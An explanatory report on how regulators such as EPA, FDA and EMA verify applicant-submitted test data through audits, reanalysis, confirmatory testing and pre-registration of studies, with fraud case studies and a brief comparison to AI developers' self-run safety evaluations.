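# How regulators check applicants' test results without repeating the tests, and what this means for AI developers' safety evaluations

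## Why regulators rely on tests run by applicants

A company needs a government's approval before it can sell a pesticide, medicine, aircraft or car, and it supplies most of the evidence itself. The company, called the applicant, runs the tests or pays a laboratory to run them, and sends the results to the regulator. The regulator judges whether the results support the applicant's claims about how well the product performs or how safe it is. Regulators repeat few of the tests, and often none. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, so regulators' experience of checking applicants' results matters for AI too.

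### The bargain

Pesticide regulation in the United States is a good example because its rules are public and detailed. US law defines a pesticide as anything a company sells to prevent, destroy, repel or mitigate a pest, including mosquito repellents and hospital disinfectants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register each product before it goes on sale. Under the legal standard given in EPA's *About Pesticide Registration*, the applicant must show that the product, in ordinary use, "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which in this law includes people.

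The burden of proof is on the applicant. EPA can refuse a product without showing that it is harmful. If the studies are missing or too weak to settle the matter, the application stalls, and the applicant bears the delay.

An application to register a pesticide must include the proposed label and a statement of all the claims for the product, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's guide, *The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act Frequently Asked Questions*. The applicant must also submit studies. The National Pesticide Information Center's guide, *Data Requirements for Pesticide Registration*, lists what these studies must cover: whether the product works on the pest, how toxic it is to people, birds and fish, how far the spray drifts, how fast the chemical breaks down, and how much of it stays on the crop.

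EPA publishes guidelines on how to do each study, and the laboratory must follow good laboratory practice, a set of rules for planning and recording a study and keeping the records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Requirements for Pesticides* lets an applicant use another suitable protocol, or ask EPA to waive a study that doesn't make sense for its product. EPA may also ask for more than the standard list of studies.

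An applicant that pays for tests gets more than the registration, because other firms may not use its data to support applications for similar pesticides for ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Law* (2012). Without that protection, a rival could wait for another firm to pay for the tests and then use the results.

EPA's role is mostly to read the studies that applicants submit. The U.S. Code (2022) requires the agency to complete "data evaluation records" on these studies and give the records to the applicant. EPA's specialists combine the studies into risk assessments, and the agency decides whether to register the product, sometimes after agreeing with the applicant on stricter label directions.

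Companies in other industries also test their own products. Drug companies test their own medicines, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) center that reviews the evidence "doesn't actually test drugs itself", according to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. An aircraft maker must show that its design meets the requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations*, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) it must also run the flight tests. Carmakers measure the fuel economy of their own vehicles, and EPA confirms about 15% of the results, according to EPA's *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*.

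### Why regulators do not test everything

The most obvious reason is that testing is expensive. EPA's *Cost Estimates of Studies Required for Pesticide Registration* (2026) puts the average cost of a laboratory study of a tick repellent at $43,900, and of a field study of a mosquito repellent at $100,800. EPA's pesticide office completed 652 applications for new products in fiscal 2025, according to slides by its director (Messina 2025, *State and Regional Meetings*). One study at the mosquito price for each application would cost about $66 million, nearly half of the roughly $138 million Congress gave the whole pesticide program that year. One study per product is also very little testing, since a new active ingredient needs dozens, a few of which run for two years in rats.

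EPA also has many decisions to make. Its *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026) records 1,731 completed fee-paying applications and about 10,800 smaller requests, such as minor changes to a formula. The pesticide office had the equivalent of 553 full-time staff at the end of the year, down from 809 in 2005, though scientists elsewhere in the agency now help. EPA must also re-review every registered pesticide at least once every 15 years. About 800 active-ingredient cases were due by October 2026, and EPA will need another extension to finish them, according to Mondaq's *EPA Announces The Availability Of The Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (2026).

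Speed matters to applicants and to the people who want their products. EPA's *PRIA Fee Category Table* sets a fee of $1,133,324 for a new active ingredient with a use on food. The review can take up to 36 months, even though EPA runs no experiments as part of it. In fiscal 2025 the agency finished 65% of its fee-paying applications after the legal deadline. It would miss its deadlines by far more if it had to run the studies as well as read them. Industry already complains of delay. Seed Today's *Crop protection product development averages 11.4 years, study finds* (2026) reports on research for a trade group, which has an obvious interest in making that complaint.

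Expertise is a weaker reason to rely on applicants' tests than it seems. The firm that made a chemical usually knows best how to handle and measure it, and few government laboratories could do rat studies, fish studies, spray trials and tests on human volunteers equally well. But a regulator still needs its own experts to judge the results, so relying on applicants reduces its need for laboratories and animals more than its need for expertise.

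In exchange, regulators give up a good deal of control. The applicant picks the laboratory, supplies the sample and knows about every test it ran, while the regulator may know only about those in the file. This allows selective submission, in which a firm runs several tests and sends in only the favorable ones. Regulators probably also lose some practical skill, since people who never run a test have less feel for how it can go wrong. EPA used to test disinfectants routinely in its own laboratories but stopped.

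### Five ways of checking a claim

A regulator can check an applicant's test results in several ways without repeating every test. Suppose a company wants to sell a repellent that it says keeps ticks off the skin for six hours, and supports the claim with a $43,900 laboratory study.

The check that takes the least work is *reading the submission*. A reviewer checks whether the study's design was sound, whether the laboratory tested enough people, whether some of them wore no repellent for comparison, and whether the results support the six-hour claim. The reviewer needs only the papers the applicant has sent, and the work typically takes days or weeks per study.

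EPA often does not complete even a preliminary check of applicants' data. US law gives it 45 or 90 days to check that the data are accurate, complete and consistent with the proposed label. EPA reported that 142 applications for conventional pesticides passed this check in fiscal 2025, 33 failed, and 744 never had the check completed. EPA denied no fee-paying application that year. It gave 18 a "do not grant" decision, which leaves the application pending, for reasons such as deficient or missing studies, and another 106 were withdrawn. Zero denials can be consistent with careful review, because EPA often tells applicants what is wrong and lets them send more information. But the number of denials doesn't show how many false results went undetected.

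In a *data audit*, an inspector visits the laboratory that did the test and compares the submitted results with the original records. For the repellent, those records are the notebooks, the volunteers' consent forms and the delivery notes for the ticks. The inspector needs the right to enter the laboratory, and the laboratory must have kept its records. An audit takes days on site, plus travel and preparation, and costs far less than a new study of any size. Laboratory audits are one of EPA's standard safeguards for the data applicants submit.

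*Reanalysis* means recalculating a result from the applicant's raw data without running a new test. A statistician takes the time each tick crossed onto each volunteer's arm and recalculates the protection time. This requires the full data in a usable form, not just a summary table, and a clear description of what the applicant did with them. It takes days or weeks of skilled work but no laboratory. Reanalysis can change the result even when nobody has cheated, and the FDA acknowledges that its reviewers and a drug maker may reach different conclusions from the same data.

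A *confirmatory test* is a new test of the product, which the regulator runs itself or gives to a laboratory of its choice. For the repellent, the regulator needs a sample, the method, volunteers and live ticks. The test costs about as much as the original, another $43,900, and takes as long. That is tolerable for a tick study, but repeating a two-year rat study would take another two years, however efficient the regulator is.

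*Market surveillance* is the testing of products that the regulator collects from shops or users after approval. For the repellent, someone buys a bottle in a shop and sends it to a laboratory. The regulator does not need the applicant's cooperation, and the applicant cannot choose which bottle is tested. The regulator again has to pay for a test, and also for the product. The drawback is that by the time the product is tested, people have already been relying on it for protection against ticks, perhaps for years.

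### A true result and a valid test

The repellent could pass every check on its laboratory result and still leave its buyers with tick bites if the test measured the wrong thing. Suppose the repellent washes off with sweat, but the volunteers sat still in a cool room. The records could still be honest and the arithmetic right, and a second laboratory that followed the same method would also get six hours.

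So a regulator has to establish that the result is true, meaning that the test took place as described and gave the reported numbers. It also has to establish that the test is valid, meaning that it measures what the claim is about. The pesticide rules in the Code of Federal Regulations cover both. EPA must consider how the laboratory conducted the experiment, including whether it followed its own design and whether the results were reproducible. It must also consider whether the data "fulfill the purpose(s) of the data requirement", which even a truthful study can fail to do.

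Data audits and reanalysis mainly check whether the reported results are true, not whether the test is valid. A confirmatory test by the same method has the same limit, because it repeats any flaw in the method. To check validity, a regulator needs a reviewer who understands the subject, a different kind of test, or evidence from real use.

Prescribed methods save much of this work, because the regulator can settle the question once for a whole class of products. Electric cars, for example, run their range test on rollers in a laboratory, which drains the battery less than real driving does. The result is accurate for the laboratory but not useful to drivers without a correction, so the usual method multiplies it by 0.7 to account for hard driving, heating and air conditioning. A car that covers 200 miles on the highway test therefore gets a highway range of 140 miles, as EPA explains.

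For some serious diseases, the FDA approves drugs before anyone has confirmed that they benefit patients. It relies on a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Even when everyone agrees that the tumors shrank, patients may not live longer, so the company must run further trials after approval, and the FDA may withdraw the drug if those trials don't show a benefit.

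Standard methods also change over time. EPA will not reject a study merely because the agency now recommends a different protocol, as long as the study still serves its purpose. This is fair to applicants who followed the rules at the time, but it means that the evidence for an older product may come from a method that EPA would no longer choose.

### AI developers and their own models

Like the repellent maker, an AI developer tests its own product. Before releasing a new model, it runs two broad kinds of test. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the measures against misuse or misbehavior work, for instance whether the model still refuses to help when a user tries hard to trick it. The developer publishes the results in a system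 card, a report that usually comes out with the model and can run to well over a hundred pages.

These tests vary a lot in how much time and work they take. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests companies' models from outside. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its methods, which are similar to those developers use. Software can put thousands of questions to a model and grade the answers. Other tests give the model tools and ask it to find a hidden "flag" in a target computer. Human experts also probe the model by hand, and some trials compare people who have the model's help with people who have only an internet search. Writing before February 2025, when models were much weaker, the institute expected the automated tests to take a few days and the most thorough tests to take several weeks.

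Validity is harder to establish here than with ticks. Evaluators can't let a model help with a real mass poisoning to see whether it is able to, so they use safer tasks as stand-ins. The AI Security Institute cautions that they then need evidence that the stand-ins are good ones. A low score may also mean only that the testers did not try hard enough to get the model to show its full ability. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach a model's ceiling.

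All five ways of checking have a version for AI. An outsider can read the system card, inspect the developer's records of the tests, regrade the stored answers, run a new evaluation before release, or test the released model as a customer would. But AI has no close equivalent to the pesticide rulebook. EPA tells applicants which studies to do and how to do them, and they cannot sell the product until EPA approves it. AI developers largely choose their own tests and decide how much elicitation is enough and what level of ability counts as dangerous. Laws have only begun to address these choices.

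## What reading, auditing and reanalysing submitted data can detect

A test result can mislead in several ways, and a check that exposes one fault may miss another. Suppose the tick repellent protects skin for four hours, but the company has sent EPA a study that reports six. The laboratory may have invented some volunteers, or it may have run the test honestly and then altered the records. The company may have paid for five studies and sent in only the best one, or its statistician may have picked a favorable analysis, for example by leaving out the volunteers whom the ticks reached first. The figure can also be wrong without dishonesty, because the volunteers sat still in a cool room or someone typed a 6 instead of a 4.

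| Fault | What can find it | What usually misses it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Data audit, because the original records are missing or don't fit together; reanalysis, if the invented numbers look unnatural | Reading a summary, because invented averages look normal |
| Altered records | Data audit, if the originals or computer time stamps survive | Reanalysis, because it starts from the altered numbers |
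| Selective submission | A list of studies made before they start | Reading, audit and reanalysis, because they cover only the studies in the file |
| Favorable choice of analysis | Reanalysis; reading, if the file includes the original plan | Data audit, because the records match the results |
| Invalid method | An expert reader; a different kind of test | Data audit, reanalysis and a repeat by the same method, because all of them keep the flaw |
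| Honest error | Data audit for copying mistakes; reanalysis for wrong arithmetic | Reading a summary, unless the number is implausible |

A confirmatory test could contradict the six-hour figure in most of these cases, but it would not show what went wrong. Regulators usually start with the cheaper checks.

### Fabrication and good laboratory practice

In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies for drug companies, chemical companies and government agencies, more than a third of the toxicology tests done by private US laboratories. Much of this work was false, and regulators approved medicines and pesticides based on it.

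The first clues came from reading the safety data, where mistakes and inconsistencies led an FDA expert to visit the laboratory, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a history from a professional body for research auditors. The expert found incomplete data, entirely fabricated records and animals living in unhealthy conditions. The raw data repeatedly used "TBD/TBA", which meant "too badly decomposed", according to OnePointe Solutions, a laboratory supplier. The supplier also reports that the FDA audited 867 of the laboratory's studies and found 618, or 71%, invalid. That count comes from a vendor's web page and deserves some caution, but nobody disputes that the fraud was extensive.

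A reviewer with only the final reports could have suspected some of this but proved very little. The proof was in records kept at the laboratory, which had shredded large amounts of its internal documents by June 1977. On October 21, 1983, a federal court in Chicago found three former officials guilty of mail fraud. By then, EPA had registered pesticides based on the laboratory's data, and many of those products had to undergo lengthy retesting.

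Regulators responded with rules for good laboratory practice. The FDA's took effect in June 1979, according to RQA, and EPA issued similar ones in 1983. A laboratory has to write its plan before the study begins, date and sign each entry, leave the original legible when it corrects one, and keep the raw data afterward. Staff who are not running the study have to inspect it. A determined cheat can still get around these rules, but the auditor now has records to compare with the report. A laboratory that reports results for a rat that never existed must also fabricate its weights, feeding records and post-mortem notes, and make them all agree.

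Some laboratories have cheated anyway. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry testing, points to the Craven Laboratories fraud of the 1990s, which came more than a decade after the FDA introduced its good laboratory practice rules. ENSSER also objects that good laboratory practice does not guarantee a study's scientific quality, which is correct because the rules only make a study traceable.

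The rules also do little without inspections. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that EPA had inspected between 51 and 80 laboratories a year, out of about 1,400 that ran studies for pesticide applications. At that rate, EPA would inspect each laboratory once every 18 to 27 years on average.

Auditors may not know how to spot fraud. In a review of laboratories that analyze environmental samples, EPA (1999) found that auditors had little guidance or training in detecting it. One of the agency's main contractors complained that many auditors had obviously never worked in such a laboratory. Auditors without that experience can confirm that every form is signed, but this check won't catch a competent forger.

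### What an audit of a drug trial looks like

The FDA audits hospitals and clinics that treat patients in drug trials. Inspectors concentrate on the trial's main results, side effects and any departures from the trial plan. *FDA's Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs* (Alfaro, 2024) works through a case that shows what these audits can detect.

The trial measured whether a drug improved patients' scores on a rating scale. A doctor scored each patient from 0 to 6 in ten areas and entered the scores into an electronic device. The trial's plan required the doctor to do this before the patient's three-hour infusion. But for one patient whose infusion ran from 9:30 to 12:30, the device recorded data entry starting at 12:45. For another, the infusion ended at 12:40 and entry started at 12:52.

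The doctor said that the assessments had taken place before the infusions and that the scores came from memory, but there were no paper notes to support this. The doctor would have had to remember ten scores for each of at least two patients for three hours or more. The doctor had also entered some patients' scores under a colleague's login, so the record named the wrong person.

A table of average scores would not have revealed any of this. The audit didn't show that the scores were wrong, since the doctor may have remembered accurately. The FDA classed the problems as ones for the clinic to correct voluntarily and recommended a sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the result under different assumptions. If the drug still appears to work when the doubtful scores are left out, the lapse matters much less.

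This kind of audit covers a small part of each trial. FDA inspectors usually visit two or three clinics per trial, chosen by risk, though a big trial can have more than a hundred. The agency did about 420 of these inspections in fiscal 2023, including some of drug companies and their contractors. It can approve a drug without such an inspection.

### Recalculating from patients' data

Even if an auditor finds everything in order, the company may have drawn the wrong conclusion from its records. In an invented trial, 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. Thirty people in the drug group drop out, many because of side effects, and 42 of the remaining 70 improve. In the placebo group, ten people drop out and 45 of the remaining 90 improve. The drug looks better than the placebo if the company counts only the patients who finished (60% improved, against 50%), but worse if it counts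 everyone who started and treats dropouts as failures (42% against 45%).

Both calculations use the same honest records. A careful reviewer may notice the dropouts and object to the first method. With a row of data for each patient, the reviewer can run the second method and also try less extreme assumptions about what happened to the patients who dropped out.

In the United States, drug companies routinely give the FDA patient-level data in electronic form. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, has traditionally relied on the companies' own analyses. Companies send it summaries, or lists of individual patients as PDF files, and EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* acknowledges that this can hinder analysis. The agency's committee on human medicines may ask for the raw data but does not receive them by default (Rueckbeil,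 2024, *Clinical trials raw data pilot*). So a European reviewer who doubts a calculation usually asks the company to do another one.

EMA has been testing the American approach since 2022. In its pilot, companies volunteer to send patient-level data with an application, which the regulators then analyze. The pilot had included five applications by December 2023, when the agency surveyed the people involved. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports that 83% of respondents saw some added value for the assessment and 93% saw value for planning inspections. Reviewers could answer some of their own questions without going back to the company. They found the deeper analyses most useful for complicated applications and for drugs whose benefits did not clearly outweigh their risks. The regulators also found they were short of statistical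 programmers and of people who knew the data formats.

The pilot had grown to thirteen applications by December 2025, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). A parallel project on animal studies had received data for 27 applications and analyzed 15. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from an April meeting, report the most recent results and credit the pilot with "clear added value" for judging safety and effectiveness, modeling doses and overseeing trial sites. The pilot runs until the end of 2026.

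The survey is decent evidence that reviewers like having the data, but weak evidence about how many misleading results the data would expose. It covered only five applications and recorded participants' opinions, not how often a new calculation overturned a company's result. The companies had also volunteered, and a company with an analysis to hide had good reason not to.

That last problem should shrink, because a new EU medicines law will oblige companies to submit electronic trial data with most first applications to EMA. The EU published the law on December 3, 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*. Regulators will still decide how much to do with the data. Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, suggests reserving fuller statistical analysis for cases such as complex applications and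 uncooperative companies. Regulators will also have less time, because the law cuts the scientific assessment of a new medicine from 210 days to 180.

### Data that look too alike

Patient-level data can also expose fabrication, sometimes after the paperwork has passed inspection. The clearest cases involve generic drugs. The maker of a generic has to show bioequivalence, which means that its pill puts about the same amount of drug into the blood, at about the same speed, as the brand-name version. It doesn't repeat the original trials.

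In a typical study, healthy volunteers take the generic and the brand-name drug at different times, and a laboratory measures the drug in a series of blood samples. The two main results are the peak concentration and the total exposure over time. For each, a statistician calculates the average ratio of the generic to the brand, with a 90% confidence interval. This interval is roughly the range of true ratios that fits the data. The generic normally passes if the whole interval lies between 80% and 125% for both results.

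Panexcell, a contract laboratory in Navi Mumbai, India, ran such studies for several drug companies. FDA inspectors visited in November 2019. In one study of 24 volunteers the average ratio for peak concentration was 100.5%, with an interval from 87% to 116%, which is a comfortable pass. The inspectors asked Panexcell to recalculate it for the first twelve volunteers and the last twelve separately. As the FDA later set out in a letter to the firm, the results were these:

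| Volunteers | Average ratio, peak concentration | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 71.3% | 64.8%–78.4% | Fail |
| 13–24 | 141.8% | 124.3%–161.8% | Fail |
| All 24 | 100.5% | 86.9%–116.3% | Pass |

The study passed only because its two halves failed in opposite directions and canceled out. The averages are geometric, so the overall figure is the square root of 0.713 × 1.418, or about 1.005. Judging by the intervals, the gap between the halves is about seven times its standard error. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large, even allowing for the FDA having chosen where to split the volunteers after seeing the data.

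The ratios in the two halves are also nearly reciprocals, since 1 divided by 0.713 is 1.40. That pattern would appear if somebody realized halfway through that the generic was failing and began swapping its blood samples with the brand's. The FDA concluded that the firm had submitted falsified data, but did not explain in detail what had happened.

In a second study, several pairs of volunteers had almost identical curves of drug concentration over time. People absorb and clear drugs at different speeds, so two people's curves should rarely be this similar. The FDA took the matches as a sign of sample substitution, in which, for example, one person's blood goes into two people's tubes.

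Panexcell's defense shows why other checks had not resolved the question. The firm remeasured some of the stored samples and got consistent results, but remeasuring a sample only confirms how much drug is in it and can't show whose blood it is. Panexcell also removed the suspicious volunteers and found that the study still passed. The FDA replied that the firm had given no reason for removing them, and that nobody could any longer be sure of the remaining volunteers. When Panexcell argued that the drug in the first study varied a lot from person to person, the FDA answered that high variability made two neat groups *less* likely.

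After the inspection, FDA analysts used data the agency already held to find matching curves, split groups or both in eleven more Panexcell studies. This recurrence strengthened the FDA's case, because 24 volunteers make 276 possible pairs and a few of those might match closely by luck. The laboratory's own investigations found nothing wrong with how it had run any of the eleven studies.

On September 15, 2021, the FDA rejected all data from all of Panexcell's studies, including two in which it agreed with the firm that there were no anomalies. It reached a similar conclusion about Synchron, a laboratory in Ahmedabad that its inspectors had visited in the same week of 2019 as Panexcell. The FDA gave drug makers that had relied on either firm 30 days to say whether they would repeat their studies elsewhere or withdraw their products, according to its *Questions and Answers Regarding Data Integrity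 Violations*. By then nearly two years had passed since the inspections, and the products were already on sale.

In June 2024 the FDA declared studies by another contract laboratory, Synapse Labs, unacceptable and downgraded the equivalence ratings of several generics. EMA had acted first, according to Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse's Clinical Trials 'Unacceptable'*. The FDA has also used the method on data that don't come from blood samples. In October 2025 it asked CCIC Huatongwei, a Chinese laboratory that tests medical devices, to explain anomalies in its animal records across numerous studies of muscle implants and skin reactions.

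These methods work best against careless forgers. People are bad at inventing random variation, and copying a real person's data is quicker than inventing new data, so careless fraud leaves patterns. Someone who adds convincing noise to each copy may leave none. Panexcell told the FDA that it had introduced a procedure for "verification of similar PK profiles" (concentration curves). A laboratory could use such a procedure to find honest mistakes, but also to remove evidence of fraud before submitting its data.

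### Studies that the regulator never sees

None of these checks does much to detect selective submission. Suppose a worthless repellent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing any single study by luck. If the company runs ten studies, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company then submits only a passing study, reviewers will find real volunteers, matching records and correct arithmetic, even though the repellent doesn't work.

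An audit can't easily find the other nine, because an auditor starts from a submitted study and works back to its records. Good laboratory practice requires a laboratory to keep a master list of its studies, so an inspector might notice an abandoned study at the same laboratory, but not if the company used a different laboratory for each attempt. Reanalysis can't find the missing studies either, because it covers only the data that were submitted. GAO has found this weakness in the data supporting American disinfectants.

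The remedy is to record the study before anyone knows its results. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) requires this for pesticides, food additives, genetically modified crops and several other products. Companies must notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses the risks of these products, of the studies they commission to support an application. The rules have applied since March 27, 2021, according to the European Commission's *Reinforcing trust in scientific studies on food products*. EUbusiness reported at the time that the Commission, which proposed the law, wanted to ensure that applicants "do not hold back unfavourable studies".

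When the application arrives, EFSA can compare it with the list. If the company notified five studies and submitted one, it has to explain what happened to the other four. Without a good explanation, the application is invalid and the company loses at least six months. The laboratory has to notify each study too, so a company that wants to hide one needs the laboratory to break the law as well.

This works because the company must declare its studies at the start, before it knows which will go badly, so it can't leave out just those. A rule that only required applicants to declare all their results afterward would depend on the honesty of the people it was meant to check, because they could leave out the bad ones.

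Notification has gaps. A company might run small informal trials first and notify only the version that it expects to pass. A list shows only that a study exists, so someone at the regulator has to read it and follow up on missing results. The system also suits tests that are slow, expensive and done by outside laboratories. An AI developer can run an automated evaluation many times a day on its own computers, with no contractor to report the runs. A similar rule for AI would therefore need some other record, such as a log that the developer can't edit.

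If a result remains in doubt after all the reading, the EU law provides for a *verification study*, a new study to check evidence that EFSA has used in a risk assessment. The Commission may ask EFSA to commission one in exceptional circumstances. A verification study may go further than the one it checks, so it could expose an invalid method as well as a false result. EFSA can't begin one on its own initiative, so if its scientists distrust a result, they have to persuade the Commission that the circumstances are exceptional. It is unclear how often the Commission has used this power, but the law's wording suggests that it should be rare. The Commission can also send fact-finding missions to laboratories, according to EUbusiness.

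## What happened when the US stopped testing disinfectants

Nobody can see whether a disinfectant has killed the germs on a hospital counter, so EPA requires companies to prove that their disinfectants work. It leaves buyers to judge most other pesticides, because they notice when those fail. Until 1982 EPA checked some of the companies' proof for disinfectants in its own laboratory at Beltsville, Maryland. For the next nine years it relied on the data companies sent in.

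The end of US disinfectant testing is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what happens when a regulator stops running its own tests. The results are hard to interpret because the test methods were in dispute and nobody sampled products the same way before and after the change.

### The end of testing in 1982

Before products were registered, the Beltsville laboratory ran confirmatory tests on a few of the strongest claims, such as killing bacterial spores. After registration, it tested samples from the market. Both programs were small. According to GAO's *EPA Lacks Assurance They Work* (1990), the laboratory tested an average of 127 market samples a year from 1973 to 1982, and only 47 in 1982. But the confirmatory tests did change some labels. In 1974, after its product failed, one company lengthened the exposure time it proposed for killing spores to 10 hours.

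EPA stopped mainly to save money. It also told Congress that it was testing too little and so giving users a false sense of security. A hospital that thinks the government checks every product may be less careful than one that knows it doesn't, so the second argument has some merit. But it depends on hospitals knowing that the checks have stopped, and GAO found that health-care providers still took an EPA registration as evidence that a product worked.

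EPA expected states, users and the industry to take over the testing. By 1989 only five states tested disinfectants, and GAO found no hospital or restaurant group with a routine testing program. Most of the officials GAO interviewed in other states said they relied on EPA's judgment.

A state that found a bad product could act only within its own borders. One company's disinfectant, which had nine brand names, failed tests in one state. The company recalled it there but kept selling it everywhere else.

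### What GAO found in 1990

GAO concluded that EPA did not know whether disinfectants killed the germs named on their labels. Its best-known figure, that up to 20% of disinfectants on the market might be ineffective, came from estimates, not a survey. In 1983 the head of EPA's compliance staff had guessed that a random sample would show a failure rate of up to 20%, and other people GAO consulted put the rate between 5% and 20%.

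The measured failure rates varied much more:

| Who tested | Years | Samples that failed | How the tests differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, Beltsville | 1978–82 | 42% | Small program, down to 47 samples in 1982 |
| Florida | 1983–89 | 22% | Concentrated on frequent failures and hospital products |
| North Carolina | 1983–89 | 4% | More lenient pass mark than EPA's |
| Mississippi | 1983–89 | 2% | Random choice of products; no organic matter added |
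| Wisconsin | 1988–89 | About 30% | Sanitizers for surfaces that touch food |
| Virginia | 1988–89 | About 40% | Hard water and organic matter added, whatever the label claimed |

These numbers are not reliable evidence of a trend, because the states used different methods. Mississippi picked products at random and Florida sought out bad ones, which could account for much of the gap between them. Virginia added organic matter, which makes disinfectants less effective, even to products whose makers had never claimed they would work under those conditions.

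The 42% figure means products were failing often while EPA was still testing, so the record can't show that ending the tests in 1982 made disinfectants worse. It does show that EPA gave up its main way of finding the bad ones, and that nobody else took over that work.

EPA inspectors were still supposed to visit each laboratory that tested disinfectants about every two years. GAO counted 92 laboratories whose disinfectant studies had reached EPA since 1985. The inspection office knew of 12 of them and had inspected 9, but those nine had produced about 40% of the studies. The office had missed some other busy laboratories because it hadn't checked EPA's own archive for them. It also took nearly five times as long as its target to inspect a laboratory and finish the report.

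### Why audits missed selective submission

Better inspections would not have solved the problem that worried GAO most, which was selective submission. GAO's argument goes like this:

1. The standard tests can give different results for the same product.
2. A company can repeat a test until the product passes.
3. EPA's reviewers see only the results that the company submits. EPA reads the law as requiring companies to report failures too, but a reviewer can't tell when one is missing.
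4. An auditor who visits the laboratory relies on its staff to find the records, and they can hand over only the records of the passing test.
5. EPA's inspectors rarely see a disinfectant test in progress, because the tests are short and EPA doesn't know when they are happening. No test tubes remain afterward.

If this is right, neither a reviewer nor an auditor can distinguish a product that passed its only test from one that passed once in five attempts. GAO concluded that EPA could find out only by testing the product.

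There was good evidence that companies submitted passing results and left out failures. One auditor happened to find failing results for a popular household product whose file at EPA contained only passes. Two companies told GAO that they had obtained mixed results and submitted only the passes. An EPA strategy paper of June 1990 called the practice "widespread". People from the industry had joked about it at a national meeting the year before, with EPA and GAO staff present.

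I find the companies' own complaints almost as telling.

Companies argued that the tests were so inconsistent, and the pass mark so strict, that good products could fail. If so, EPA's files should have contained many failed tests, but companies rarely submitted one. Either the tests were more consistent than the companies said, or the companies were leaving failures out of their submissions.

But GAO's conclusion goes a little too far. An EPA retest shows whether the product works, but not whether the company hid earlier failures. If results vary as much as the argument requires, a good product can also fail EPA's test. Retesting isn't the only remedy either, since the European Union now addresses the same problem by requiring companies to give notice of studies before they start.

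EPA's auditors also suggested sending each laboratory samples whose effectiveness EPA already knew. This would expose a laboratory that couldn't do the test properly, but not a company that threw away failed results.

### How repeating a test turns a failure into a pass

In EPA's standard test for hospital disinfectants, a technician dries bacteria onto 60 small steel cylinders, treats them with the product, and checks whether bacteria still grow from each cylinder. The product passes if bacteria grow from no more than one.

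A hypothetical disinfectant that leaves living bacteria in 5% of tubes will, on average, show growth in three tubes out of 60, so it ought to fail. If each tube is independent of the others, the chance of no growth in any tube is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, and the chance of growth in exactly one is 60 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹, or 14.5%. The product therefore passes about 19% of the time. If the company runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8084⁵, or about 65%.

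EPA's full requirement was stricter than this. The company had to test each of three batches against three kinds of bacteria, for a total of nine sets of 60 tubes. The invented product would pass all nine at the first attempt about once in three million tries. But the extra sets protect the public only if the company has to report every set it runs. If it could rerun each failed set separately and report only the passes, it would need about 47 sets on average to collect nine passes, because each pass takes about five attempts.

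The same rule often fails a much better product. If only 1% of tubes show growth, the product passes a single set 88% of the time but all nine sets only 31% of the time. An honest company with this product would have good reason to think a failure was bad luck and to repeat the test.

### Testing resumes in 1991

EPA responded to GAO's report by starting the Antimicrobial Testing Program in 1991. The program tested two kinds of products already on sale, hospital disinfectants and products claimed to kill tuberculosis bacteria. GAO had also recommended bringing back confirmatory tests before registration, but EPA did not do so.

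EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reviewed the results nearly two decades later in *EPA Needs to Assure Effectiveness of Antimicrobial Pesticide Products* (2010). As of July 2010, EPA had tested 379 of the 656 registered hospital disinfectants. More than a third of the hospital disinfectants tested since 2004 had failed, as had half of the products tested for tuberculosis claims.

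The watchdog also examined a random sample of 23 failed products. EPA had first tested them an average of 14 years after registering them, and a hospital could have been using one of them all that time. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because many of the products were registered before the testing program began.

A failure did not always lead to quick action either. EPA referred 12 of the 23 products to its enforcement staff, and nine of the makers recalled their products, paid fines or did both. EPA treated the other 11 more gently, for example by letting the maker change the label or ask for a retest. Five of those were still waiting for a retest an average of 3.8 years after the first test, and were probably still on sale.

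EPA replied that it had already tested most of the disinfectants that hospitals used. Makers had told it that 143 products were not in production, and EPA found only about 5% of these for sale online. This fairly answers the complaint that EPA had left 40% of products untested, but it doesn't address the failure rate among those it had tested.

### Why samples from the makers weakened enforcement

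Until December 2008, federal and state inspectors collected the samples. This was slow and expensive, so EPA began asking makers to ship samples to its laboratories voluntarily. The number of hospital disinfectants EPA tested rose from 25 in 2009 to 114 in 2010.

But EPA had not asked the makers to document the chain of custody, the record of who held a sample at each step. Without it, a company facing a fine could argue that the sample had become contaminated on the way. EPA's enforcement staff said they couldn't pursue such cases. EPA therefore used milder regulatory measures for 25 of the 32 failed products that makers had shipped. In the year to September 2010, inspectors collected no samples for the program, and EPA took no enforcement action on failed products.

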